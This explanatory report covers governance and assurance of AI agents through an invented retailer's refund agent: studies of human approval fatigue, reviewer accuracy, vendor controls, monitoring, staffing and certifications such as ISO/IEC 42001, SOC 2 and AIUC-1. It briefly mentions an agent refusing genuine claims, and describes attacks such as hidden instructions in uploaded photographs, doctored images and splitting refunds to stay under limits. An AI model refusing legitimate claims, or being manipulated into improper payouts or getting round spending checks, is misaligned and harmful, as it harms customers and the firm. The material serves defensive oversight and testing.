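Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people reject dangerous commands when an AI agent asks for permission to run them. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, its programming agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

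Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so real users might be more careful. The company's usage data is harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Most individual commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, and a user may reject a plan because they want something else.

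Other work supports the idea that people tire of approving things. Software practitioners told the researchers behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that they had given up reviewing agents' records because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents working with files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

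The information a reviewer sees affects the review. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Some of these requests looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what the agent had done earlier.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
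|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from linking the steps could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

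Better displays can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. The new display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

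Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

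In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted (29% of the smaller errors and 55% of the largest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they had spotted a problem.

None of these studies involved refunds, but they suggest which errors the retailer's supervisors would catch. A supervisor would probably notice a £900 refund on a £90 kettle, at least early in a shift, but might miss a return that arrived two days late, especially after 50 routine approvals. Lowering the approval threshold from £200 to £50 could therefore backfire, because supervisors would see many more harmless requests and might pay less attention to each. Showing the order date, the photograph and the customer's past refunds beside the approval button would probably help more.

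The retailer can measure how well its supervisors catch errors by planting some in their queue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this method, along with moving reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers with the right expertise. Suppose that in September the retailer adds 50 claims with doctored photographs to the queue, with payment blocked, and supervisors stop 20 of them. That 40% catch rate is half of what the finance director had assumed when accepting the residual risk. At that rate, 144 of the 240 improper refunds in the app would get through each month. Adding the website's 60 would bring the total to 204 in 40,000 conversations, or 0.51%, and the retailer's claim of fewer than 1 in 200 would no longer hold. Fifty claims is a small sample, and the true catch rate could plausibly be between 26% and 55%, but the result is bad enough to justify a new count.

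### Controls over a bought model

COSO notes that firms that buy a model have a limited view of the vendor's training data, model updates and internal controls. NIST recommends that these firms monitor the models as part of normal maintenance and have a plan for failures at high-risk suppliers.

The retailer's best protection is to keep its important controls outside the vendor's model. The spending limit, the daily cap and the payment log run on the retailer's own systems, so they should keep working if an update makes the model easier to trick. The assessor can check this by sending a £5,000 refund request directly to a test copy of the refund tool, bypassing the model.

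Other controls depend on the contract. The retailer can ask for a fixed model version, notice of updates, and prompt reports of security incidents. It will usually have to rely on an outside auditor's report to assess the vendor's internal controls. It also needs a fallback for when the vendor's service goes down, and the only convincing way to test one is to switch the agent off for an hour and see whether staff can handle the queue.

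Some of the riskiest changes come from the buyer's own staff. COSO advises treating prompts, thresholds and connections to data sources as strictly as any other controlled setting. Fixing the model version does little to reduce this risk if one engineer can rewrite the agent's instructions without a second person's approval.

### Monitoring and when to test again

COSO recommends that monitoring be continuous, or become more so, because models, prompts and data change often. For the refund agent, the easiest measure to watch is the number of refunds, which is normally about 930 a week. Chance alone would rarely push the weekly count above 1,020, so the retailer might set its alert there. Sales and holidays would cause some false alarms.

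This alert would catch a new trick that added 150 refunds a week, but it would never have caught the doctored photographs. Those added only about 56 refunds a week and had done so since the app launched, so they were already included in the 930. To find a steady fault like that, someone has to read a random sample of conversations.

Some events should trigger a new test even if every chart looks normal. The retailer should list these events in advance, because people are tempted to call a change minor once it has happened.

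| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | Saved conversations first, then a fresh random sample |
| The agent gets a new tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses | Attacks that combine tools, such as redirecting a parcel and then claiming it never arrived |
| A new group of users arrives, such as business customers | A separate sample from that group, which an overall average could hide |
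| An incident occurs | The control that should have stopped it, and older logs for the same failure |
| The retailer changes its returns policy | The definition of an improper refund, and any test that relies on it |

An incident may require a shutdown before any retest. NIST's framework includes deciding who is responsible for deactivating a system that isn't working as intended, and making sure that responsibility is understood. At the retailer, the on-call manager should know they are allowed to turn off refunds without first asking the head of customer service.

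### How the main frameworks organise controls

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, first released in January 2023 and now under revision, divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, accountability and suppliers. Map covers the system's purpose, setting and possible effects. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers setting priorities, responding to risks and recovering from incidents. The functions contain 72 outcomes, which NIST says are not a checklist. A typical outcome is that the firm has determined and documented its risk tolerance. The assessor has to turn this into something testable, such as the 10% limit on missing approvals.

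ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, duties and review routines for governing AI. Its Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relationships with suppliers and customers. An organisation decides which controls it needs and explains any it leaves out in a statement of applicability. An assessor can therefore check the retailer against its own list, which is easier than checking it against NIST's outcomes. But the controls are still general; for example, Annex A includes monitoring a system in operation but doesn't specify how many refunds to sample.

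NIST's security overlays should eventually be more specific. They adapt controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, to particular uses. In an outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) gives the example of least privilege, which means granting people, models and services only the access they need. For the refund agent, this might mean access to the current customer's orders but not to other customers' orders.

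NIST's project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is well behind its published schedule. In January 2026, NIST planned to release the first two drafts for public comment by the end of June, leave the volume on AI agents until last, and finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project's page still listed only a 2025 concept paper and the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. The update renamed the project after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

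Organisations can adopt as many of the overlays' suggestions as they like. The overlays deal with security, so they would help against a customer who hides instructions in a photograph, but not against an agent that is too generous.

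## The roles a firm needs to staff

Every control needs someone to run it, and most need someone else to check it. A firm also has to decide who can stop a release if the checks fail. All the staffing figures below for the refund agent are invented.

### The three lines model

Many firms divide this work using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line is the staff who run a product or service and own its risks. The second line is specialists, such as risk managers and compliance officers, who advise those staff, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks everyone else's work and reports to the board.

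At the retailer, the head of customer service owns the refund agent and answers for its losses. A risk manager might ask her what evidence she has that supervisors stop four in five doctored photographs, and press for a test if she has none. An internal auditor would later check whether anyone ran the test and acted on the result.

Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already used "three lines of defence", according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history and critique from a risk software vendor. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published its own version in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020, after critics pointed out that businesses also have to take risks to succeed. It revised the model again on 8 July 2026, with boards as the main audience, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of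 Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) says the core structure has not changed.

Internal audit gets its independence from the board. Under the IIA's *Three Lines Model* (2020), the board oversees the hiring and firing of the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and can meet the head without management present. Risk specialists lack this protection. Some report directly to the board, but the IIA still counts them as part of management and "never fully independent" of it, so a board that hears only from its risk manager has had no independent check.

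Norman Marks, a governance and risk specialist, thinks the definition of the second line is now too vague to be useful. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, he points out that information security staff design and run controls but also advise and challenge other teams, so they seem to belong in two lines. He credits the 2026 revision with the wording "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", though the 2020 text already had it. His objection about security staff is fair, but a firm can deal with it by assigning tasks, rather than whole departments, to lines. When security staff set the refund tool's permissions, they are running a control, and somebody else should test those permissions.

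### Ten roles around one system

IAPP, a professional association that began with privacy staff, published a guide to these jobs on 30 September 2026. The guide separates executives accountable for oversight from the professionals who do the work, as Casovan explains in *AI Governance Skills Framework*. Job titles vary between firms, and the table below shows one workable arrangement for the refund agent.

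| Role | Daily work | Product | Main skills | Reports to | May block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System owner (first line) | Decides what the agent may do; follows refunds and complaints | Statement of intended use | Knowledge of the business | Accountable executive | Any change to the agent |
| Evaluation lead (first line) | Designs tests, draws samples, reads failures | Test report for each version | Statistics, programming | Head of engineering | A version that misses the agreed limit |
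| AI risk manager (second line) | Questions estimates; tracks controls | Risk register | Risk analysis, persistence | Chief risk officer | A launch with too much residual risk |
| Documentation or quality lead (second line) | Matches records to the live version | Inventory and system file | Record-keeping, clear writing | Head of quality | A release with missing records |
| Legal and privacy staff (second line) | Review contracts, data use and customer terms | Legal advice, privacy assessment | Consumer and data protection law | General counsel | An unlawful use of data |
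| Security lead (both) | Limits access; attacks the agent | Security review | Security testing | Chief information security officer | A new tool or data connection |
| Independent validator (second line) | Repeats key tests on fresh cases | Validation report | The evaluation lead's skills, plus distance from the project | Chief risk officer | First use, or use after a major change |
| Internal auditor (third line) | Checks whether the other roles do their jobs | Audit report | Evidence-gathering, interviewing | Board's audit committee | Nothing, but can take a problem to the board |
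| Accountable executive | Settles disputes; accepts risk up to a limit | Signed release decision | Judgement, authority over budgets | Chief executive | Any launch |
| Board committee | Sets the limit on risk; questions executives | Minutes and risk limits | Enough AI knowledge to doubt an answer | Full board | Any risk above the executive's limit |

The evaluation lead and the validator do nearly the same job, but the evaluation lead works with the engineers every day and tests each version as it appears, while the validator stays out of development and tests with conversations the engineers have never seen.

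An evaluation lead doesn't need a large permanent team. TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, lets any employee join the group that attacks its AI tools before release, according to Fuelle and Sentinella's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). A retailer could borrow a few customer-service staff for an afternoon to help with testing, since they know how people try to get refunds they aren't owed.

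The internal auditor can't block a release, because approving releases is a management decision and an auditor who had approved one could not later judge that decision independently.

### Duties to keep apart

The builder of a system should not also be its independent validator, because of the reused tests and conflicting incentives described earlier. Similarly, the head of internal audit should not audit work that they manage or recently managed. Under the IIA's 2020 text, if the head of internal audit takes on risk management, a qualified third party must provide any independent assurance the board wants on it. In the IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, a survey of more than 3,000 internal audit and risk professionals in autumn 2025, 32% said that their head of internal audit also had some second-line duties. Of that group, 57% named enterprise risk management (the company-wide process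 for handling risks) and 39% named compliance. The survey's partners were Baker Tilly, an accounting and advisory firm, and Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software.

Respondents disagreed about whether closer ties between the two lines help. Some said that sharing information reduces duplicated work, while others warned that auditors end up reviewing their own work, or that managers relax because "audit will catch it". In August, the IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026) reported to boards that 80% of those surveyed saw shared duties as no threat to internal audit's independence. This finding is weak reassurance because many of the respondents were internal auditors judging their own independence.

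Smaller conflicts of interest matter too. The engineer who edits the agent's instructions shouldn't be the only person who approves the edit. A supervisor who approves refunds shouldn't also compile the figure for improper refunds. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch date shouldn't be the only one who can accept the launch's risks.

Other duties combine well. The IIA lets one person hold first-line and second-line roles, and a small firm has little choice but to combine them. The same employee can keep the risk register and the system file, since both involve asking colleagues what has changed.

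### Two illustrative staffing plans

The plans below are for the same refund agent at two invented firms, a retailer with 80 employees and a large bank that uses the agent to refund card fees.

| Role | Retailer of 80 people | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| System owner | Head of customer service, 3 days a month | Head of card services |
| Evaluation lead | Data analyst, 5 days a month | A lead and three testers |
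| AI risk manager | Operations manager, 4 days a month, including documentation | One manager for ten AI systems |
| Documentation lead | The operations manager again | One specialist for the same ten systems |
| Legal and privacy | Outside law firm, 6 days a year | A lawyer and a privacy specialist, both part-time on AI |
| Security | IT manager, 1 day a month; outside attack test, 5 days a year | Two security testers for a month before launch |
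| Independent validator | Outside testing firm, 15 days a year | Three validators for six weeks before launch |
| Internal auditor | Outside accountant, 5 days a year, reporting to a non-executive director | Two auditors for eight weeks every two years |
| Accountable executive | Finance director, 1 day a month | Chief operating officer |
| Board committee | Full board, once a quarter | Risk committee and audit committee |

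The retailer's own staff spend 14 days a month on this work, or about 0.7 of a full-time job. The retailer also buys 31 days of outside help a year, which would cost £31,000 at £1,000 a day.

That is more than the £28,800 a year (£2,400 a month) of improper refunds the finance director had accepted in the messaging app, so the plan would be poor value if that figure were right. The catch rate measured with the planted photographs puts the true cost at £86,400 a year. An outside validator who discovered this could save the retailer up to £57,600 a year, if the retailer then fixed the control.

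The retailer's plan has weak points. The data analyst should report to the finance director on this work, or she might be testing her own manager's system. The operations manager may hesitate to challenge the head of customer service, who is a peer and perhaps a friend. The outside testing firm must not also repair the agent.

The bank may not be free to choose a simpler plan. The Central Bank of the UAE, for example, requires banks to use three lines of defence for operational risk and to separate duties appropriately. The bank's teams are more independent than the retailer's staff, but they can more easily leave a problem unchecked. The evaluation team might assume that the security team checks uploaded documents for forgery, when that team checks them only for hidden instructions. A list of possible failures with one person's name beside each would expose the gap.

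Adding another layer of staff might make this worse. Some financial firms place risk specialists inside the business in a "line 1.5", between the first and second lines. *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, warns that splitting lines this way can dilute or fragment responsibility.

### Who answers for a bought model

The retailer built the agent on the vendor's model. Its engineers wrote the instructions and connected the agent to the refund tool and the messaging app. The retailer is therefore the agent's developer as well as a deployer of the vendor's model, and each duty needs an owner in one company and often a contact in the other.

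| Matter | Vendor | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests the general model and states its limits | Evaluation lead tests the agent with the retailer's policy and customers |
| Model update | Gives notice and describes the changes | Evaluation lead retests; system owner decides when to switch |
| New attack on the model | Fixes the model and warns customers | Security lead restricts the refund tool until the fix arrives |
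| Wrong refund or refusal | Supplies any records it holds | System owner corrects the payment and answers the customer |

The vendor's column depends on the contract, and under a standard contract the vendor may commit to much less. Kim and colleagues' responsibility matrix, described earlier, is convenient for recording how responsibilities are divided in a single assessment.

A duty can go unmet even when the vendor does its part. Suppose the vendor emails a month's notice of an update to the engineer who opened the account, but she has since left, so nobody at the retailer retests the agent. A shared mailbox and a named deputy would prevent this.

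Buyers may also check too little because they trust the seller. Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026) reports that 92% of leaders trust their AI vendors. Vanta sells compliance software, so it benefits if readers find that figure alarming.

### What workforce surveys show

The report by Fuelle and Sentinella, which IAPP produced with the AI governance software company Credo AI, has the most detailed figures on team size. It draws on answers from more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024, so it is now somewhat dated. About 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance, and 78% expected to need between one and ten people for it over the next year. The average was 9.8, probably raised by a few very large teams. The report describes this figure in one place as people to be given AI governance work and in another as additional staff, so it isn't clear whether it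 includes existing employees.

About 64% of respondents considered their AI governance budget too small, and 18% considered it sufficient. The survey report gives two figures for the share who had trouble finding qualified people, 31% in a chart and 23.5% in the summary.

Much of the work seems to go to people who already have another job. In the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report*, based on a 2024 survey, 80% of respondents had taken on duties beyond privacy, and 68% of those (about 54% of all respondents) had taken on AI governance. Meanwhile, privacy teams may be shrinking. ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors and risk staff, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report and found that the median team had five people, down from eight a year earlier.

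People who do both jobs earn more, according to the *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025), which is based on an IAPP survey of more than 1,600 people in March and April 2025.

| Work | Median pay |
|---|---|
| Privacy only | $123,000 |
| AI governance only | $151,800 |
| Privacy and AI governance | $169,700 |
| Technical AI governance in the technology sector | $221,000 |

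These gaps don't show that adding AI duties raises pay, because the people with both jobs may be more senior or live in richer countries. At least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certification, so the sample probably isn't representative of everyone who does this work.

In a British survey by the recruitment firm Barclay Simpson (2026), 56% of employers of privacy and AI governance staff said that staff shortages were affecting performance, and 95% said skilled privacy staff were hard to find. Recruitment firms have a commercial interest in reporting shortages. The same publication also describes a subdued job market with little hiring, which suggests that some employers lacked the money to fund posts as well as the candidates to fill them.

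Counts of job advertisements are hard to interpret. Vanta found one governance post for every seven jobs building AI, and said that many governance advertisements didn't mention the EU AI Act. That ratio may be adequate, since one validator can serve several product teams. Advertisements also miss privacy officers who take on AI work without changing jobs. *AI Risk Compliance Jobs Report 2026*, from GSDC, which sells certifications, counted more than 1,200 open roles on three job sites between October 2025 and January 2026, but a count of vacancies alone can't show a shortage. Stanford's AI Index found that the number of AI governance roles grew by 17% in 2025, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

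### A separate department or a shared duty

Very few of the organisations that Fuelle and Sentinella surveyed had a stand-alone AI governance department. Privacy teams led the work in 22% of them, legal and compliance teams in another 22%, and IT in 17%. IAPP's membership includes many privacy professionals, so the privacy figure may be too high.

People who favour sharing the work argue that one AI product can raise privacy, security and consumer-law problems at once. Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025), in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, warn that "siloed approaches may prove to be fundamentally inadequate" for such connected risks. Existing teams also have forms, reviews and contacts they can adapt. IBM, for example, extended its privacy office's assessment system to cover AI and says this made the transition smoother.

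The argument for a separate team is that the older departments look for the risks they know. A privacy officer would ask whether the refund agent exposes customers' addresses, but might not check whether it pays out on doctored photographs. Nearly half of the organisations surveyed cited a lack of understanding of AI as an obstacle. Navrina Singh, the founder of Credo AI, which sells software for coordinating risk assessments, adds that splitting the work between departments makes those assessments inconsistent.

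Some large companies have combined the two approaches. In 2022, Mastercard merged the AI work of its privacy and data strategy teams into a central programme, whose core team brings in specialists as needed. High-risk projects go to a council led jointly by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. These are the companies' own accounts, and they don't show whether the arrangements prevented any failures.

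A firm can also put a chief AI officer in charge. JD Supra's *The State of AI* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 110 large companies in which 38.5% had such an officer or an equivalent, up from 33.1% a year earlier. If that officer's main job is to get the company to use more AI, somebody else should decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

A small central team that borrows specialists seems best for most firms, because it can keep one inventory and one set of rules without duplicating the legal department. A retailer of 80 people can do the same with a single coordinator. Which department these people sit in probably matters less than whether they have the authority to stop a project.

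### When nobody can stop a release

Suppose the retailer's evaluation lead tests a new version of the agent, finds that the results don't support the claim of fewer than 1 in 200, and objects to the release. Her job description says that she "advises on" releases, so the product manager, who wants the new version live before a weekend sale, releases it anyway.

None of the surveys measures how often this happens. But in Fuelle and Sentinella's survey, 44% said the lack of a clear mandate for AI governance made reporting on it harder, and 35% said AI governance lacked representation at senior levels. Organisations with an AI governance committee were less likely to report either problem. That doesn't prove committees help, since a company that takes the work seriously may be more likely to set one up.

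The retailer can give the evaluation lead authority to block a release by making its release software require her approval. Only the accountable executive should be able to overrule her, in writing, with a reason and an expiry date. The power to overrule also protects the firm from an overcautious evaluation lead, because delay can do harm too, for example if the new version fixes a fault that causes the agent to refuse genuine claims.

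An assessor can test the evaluation lead's veto by trying to release a harmless change to a test copy without approval. The assessor should also ask about her last few objections and what happened to them. If she objected to three of the year's 12 releases and the executive overruled her every time, her veto has little practical effect. If she never objected, all 12 versions may have been good, or she may have learned that objecting was futile.

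A veto can also fail because nobody is available to use it. A committee that meets monthly can't decide what to do about a fault found on a Friday night, so each person who can stop a release needs a deputy.

### What the board should see

Boards seem more willing to oversee AI than prepared to do it. Only 10% of Fuelle and Sentinella's respondents cited a lack of board support as an obstacle, but 32% said their board didn't understand AI governance well enough. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, an EY article prompted by the accord on advanced AI, Duggan (2026) recommends more active board oversight.

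A useful quarterly report on the refund agent could fit on one page. It would give the latest improper-refund rate with its upper bound, the number of genuine claims refused, every release made despite an objection, and any audit finding past its deadline. The directors should also hear from the internal auditor without the executives present.

Boards often get separate reports from risk, compliance and audit staff, which makes gaps hard to see. *Tone at the Top* cites a 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 professionals, in which only 9% said their organisation had a mature system for combining this work. The retailer could draw up a table with rows for the website and the messaging app, and columns for testing, security review and audit. Each box would hold a name and date, so the directors could see from any empty boxes what nobody has checked.

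## Certificates and attestation reports

An insurer or customer rarely gets to read a firm's test results, control records and board minutes. It usually sees only a certificate or a signed report, and has to work out what that document covers. Suppose the vendor of the refund agent's model displays three badges on its sales page: ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. They cover different things, and none would confirm that the retailer's agent grants an improper refund in fewer than 1 in 200 conversations. (The badges, and all figures for the agent below, are invented.)

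### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that an organisation's AI management system meets that international standard. It doesn't cover any model's behaviour or anyone's expertise. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a sole trader can hold one, but only for the way they manage AI.

The certifier audits in two stages. It first reads the documents and judges whether the organisation is ready, then uses interviews and sampled records to check whether staff follow the system. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year and a full audit before renewal.

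If the retailer held this certificate, the insurer could conclude that someone at the retailer was responsible for AI risks and that the retailer had a routine for finding and correcting problems. The auditor might check that the retailer measures its improper-refund rate, but wouldn't normally measure it independently. If the agent was refunding claims based on doctored photographs, the retailer could keep its certificate as long as it had recorded the problem and was following a plan to fix it.

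The certificate's scope statement also matters, because a vendor can get a certificate that covers only its internal use of AI. A customer would learn little from such a certificate about the product on sale.

### Who checks the certifier

ISO writes standards, and separate certification bodies issue the certificates. In most countries, a certification body can sell ISO certificates without anyone having checked its work. Accreditation is meant to solve this problem. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, assesses whether a certification body is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies review one another under international agreements.

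ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including rules on conflicts of interest, liability and financing (ISO, 2025). It also specifies the mix of skills that these audits need, according to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*.

Accreditation bodies check a certifier's documents against these requirements clause by clause. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board, includes the rule that a certifier must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality. A certifier can easily write a policy that satisfies this clause, so accreditation bodies also watch certifiers audit real clients.

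In September 2025, UKAS was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers, including the British Standards Institution (BSI) and Schellman, an American audit firm, had nearly completed its accreditation process for ISO/IEC 42001, and 12 more had applications in progress. Schellman was already the first certifier ANAB had accredited for the standard (Schellman, 2026).

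A buyer can check the accreditation behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a few minutes. The certificate should name the certifier and carry the accreditation body's mark, and the accreditation body's register should list ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards for which the certifier is accredited. Accreditation for another standard, such as one on information security, doesn't cover ISO/IEC 42001.

### SOC 2 reports

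A SOC 2 report covers the controls of a company that runs systems for other businesses. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for accountants, sets the criteria. A licensed accounting firm examines the controls and signs an opinion. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Every report must include security, and the company chooses which of the others to add.

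Reports come in two types, which correspond to the tests of design and operating effectiveness described earlier. Suppose the vendor requires a second engineer to approve every change to its live model. For a Type 1 report dated 1 March, the auditor judges whether that rule is suitably designed on that date. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor also samples the changes made in those months and checks whether each one had an approval. The Type 2 report lists the tests and any exceptions, so it is much more useful to a buyer.

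METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) is a public example. METR tests AI models, and its auditor examined METR's description of a software platform and the design of its controls as of 1 August 2025. The report does not show customers whether staff followed the controls in September or whether METR's evaluations of AI models are accurate.

*The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. An auditor can sign a report with a qualified opinion, and a "SOC 2" badge looks the same whether or not the opinion is qualified. The report has no expiry date, but customers commonly ask for one whose period ended within the past year. Some accountants sign reports within days or weeks, a practice criticised in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*.

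A buyer should also look for the controls the auditor left out. The auditor may assume that customers run some of them, such as removing access when an employee leaves. A vendor that rents its model from another company can also exclude that company's controls. The audit report would then cover the vendor's offices and passwords but not the model.

### Two clean reports, different controls

SOC 2 currently has no AI-specific criteria. A company writes its own controls to meet general criteria, and the auditor tests those controls. One vendor might meet the requirement for monitoring by having staff read a sample of its agent's conversations every week, and another by setting an alert for server outages. Both could receive clean opinions, but a buyer would learn about the agent's behaviour only from the first vendor's report.

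Companies can fill the gap themselves. Schellman recommends adding AI controls, such as monitoring for unintended use and checks on AI suppliers, under the existing criteria. A company can also commission a "SOC 2+" report, in which the auditor tests controls from another framework as well.

The AICPA published a proposed revision of its SOC 2 criteria in October 2026. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the revision adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), training data, automated decisions and the disclosure of AI-generated outputs. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the revision, it will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, with earlier use allowed. A vendor that waits until that date and then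 chooses a report covering 12 months may not have one under the new criteria until early 2029.

The revision may not make reports fully comparable. Points of focus help companies and auditors apply a criterion, but under the current rules a company doesn't have to address each one. If that continues, a vendor could still receive a clean opinion without a control against prompt manipulation.

A second proposal deals with how companies describe their systems in these reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). It could matter just as much, because a buyer can't tell what a clean opinion covers unless the description identifies the models and agents in use.

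### AIUC-1 certificates

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also works in insurance, launched it in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. AIUC issues each certificate for a particular agent, a much narrower scope than a company's management system.

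Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) says the certification process usually takes four to eight weeks. The client chooses which agent to certify. AIUC compares the client's policies, documents and technical safeguards with the standard, helps fix any gaps, and then attacks the agent to see how it responds. Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

The evidence covers technical safeguards as well as written policies. For the refund agent, the auditor could find the line of code that enforces the £200 limit and compare it with the log of refunds. Schellman was the first firm AIUC authorised to do these audits, and Sensiba, another accounting firm, has provisional accreditation.

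AIUC's adversarial tests use thousands of scenarios based on real incidents, including hidden instructions, attempts to extract data, and tricks to make the agent misuse its tools. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, puts the number at more than 5,000 in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) but notes that many are variations on the same attack. It says the tests' value depends on whether the scenarios suit the agent's own tools and permissions.

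The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC retests the agent every quarter. Mindgard found no published procedure for handling an agent that fails a retest. A buyer should therefore ask for the latest quarterly result as well as the certificate.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* gives an example very close to the refund agent. AIUC sent the response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The risk in the example is that an agent makes an unauthorised refund. The client would show which tools the agent may use, the limits on them, and records of each use. The client might also require human approval for sensitive actions. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data, or make decisions outside its job.

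These checks might catch an agent that splits a £380 refund into two payments. They could easily miss the doctored photographs, because an agent that pays £50 for an undamaged kettle is using an approved tool within its limit. To find that problem, the tester would have to send fake photographs through the messaging app. As with any adversarial test, the insurer couldn't tell from the success rate how often real customers get improper refunds.

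A certificate can also cover less than a buyer expects. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, including which tools and data flows to cover. A buyer should check that the certified version is the one on sale. Zeltser adds that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society.

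KPMG's certificate covers an agent that interviews the firm's professionals to collect their expertise, according to CFO Dive. The certificate is not evidence about any other AI that KPMG uses or sells. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG called the certification "evidence of rigor" but said it doesn't eliminate risks.

### The AICPA and AIUC's joint offering

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a product that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. It is in a pilot phase. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the full launch is expected in early 2027.

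SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other. SOC 2 can show whether a vendor controls access to its systems and changes to its software, but it doesn't require anyone to test the agent by attacking it. AIUC-1 includes those attacks, but an agent's resistance to them offers little assurance if any engineer can later rewrite its instructions. Some vendors buy both. Fieldguide, an audit software company, held a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate by May 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

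A buyer of the joint product will need to know who signed what. At present, a licensed accounting firm signs the SOC 2 opinion. For AIUC-1, an auditor accredited by AIUC assesses the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. One firm could do both audits, since Schellman and Sensiba are accounting firms as well as AIUC-1 auditors. But if these roles stay the same, the accountant's opinion on the SOC 2 controls won't extend to AIUC's test results, though a buyer who sees the AICPA's name on the product could easily assume that it does.

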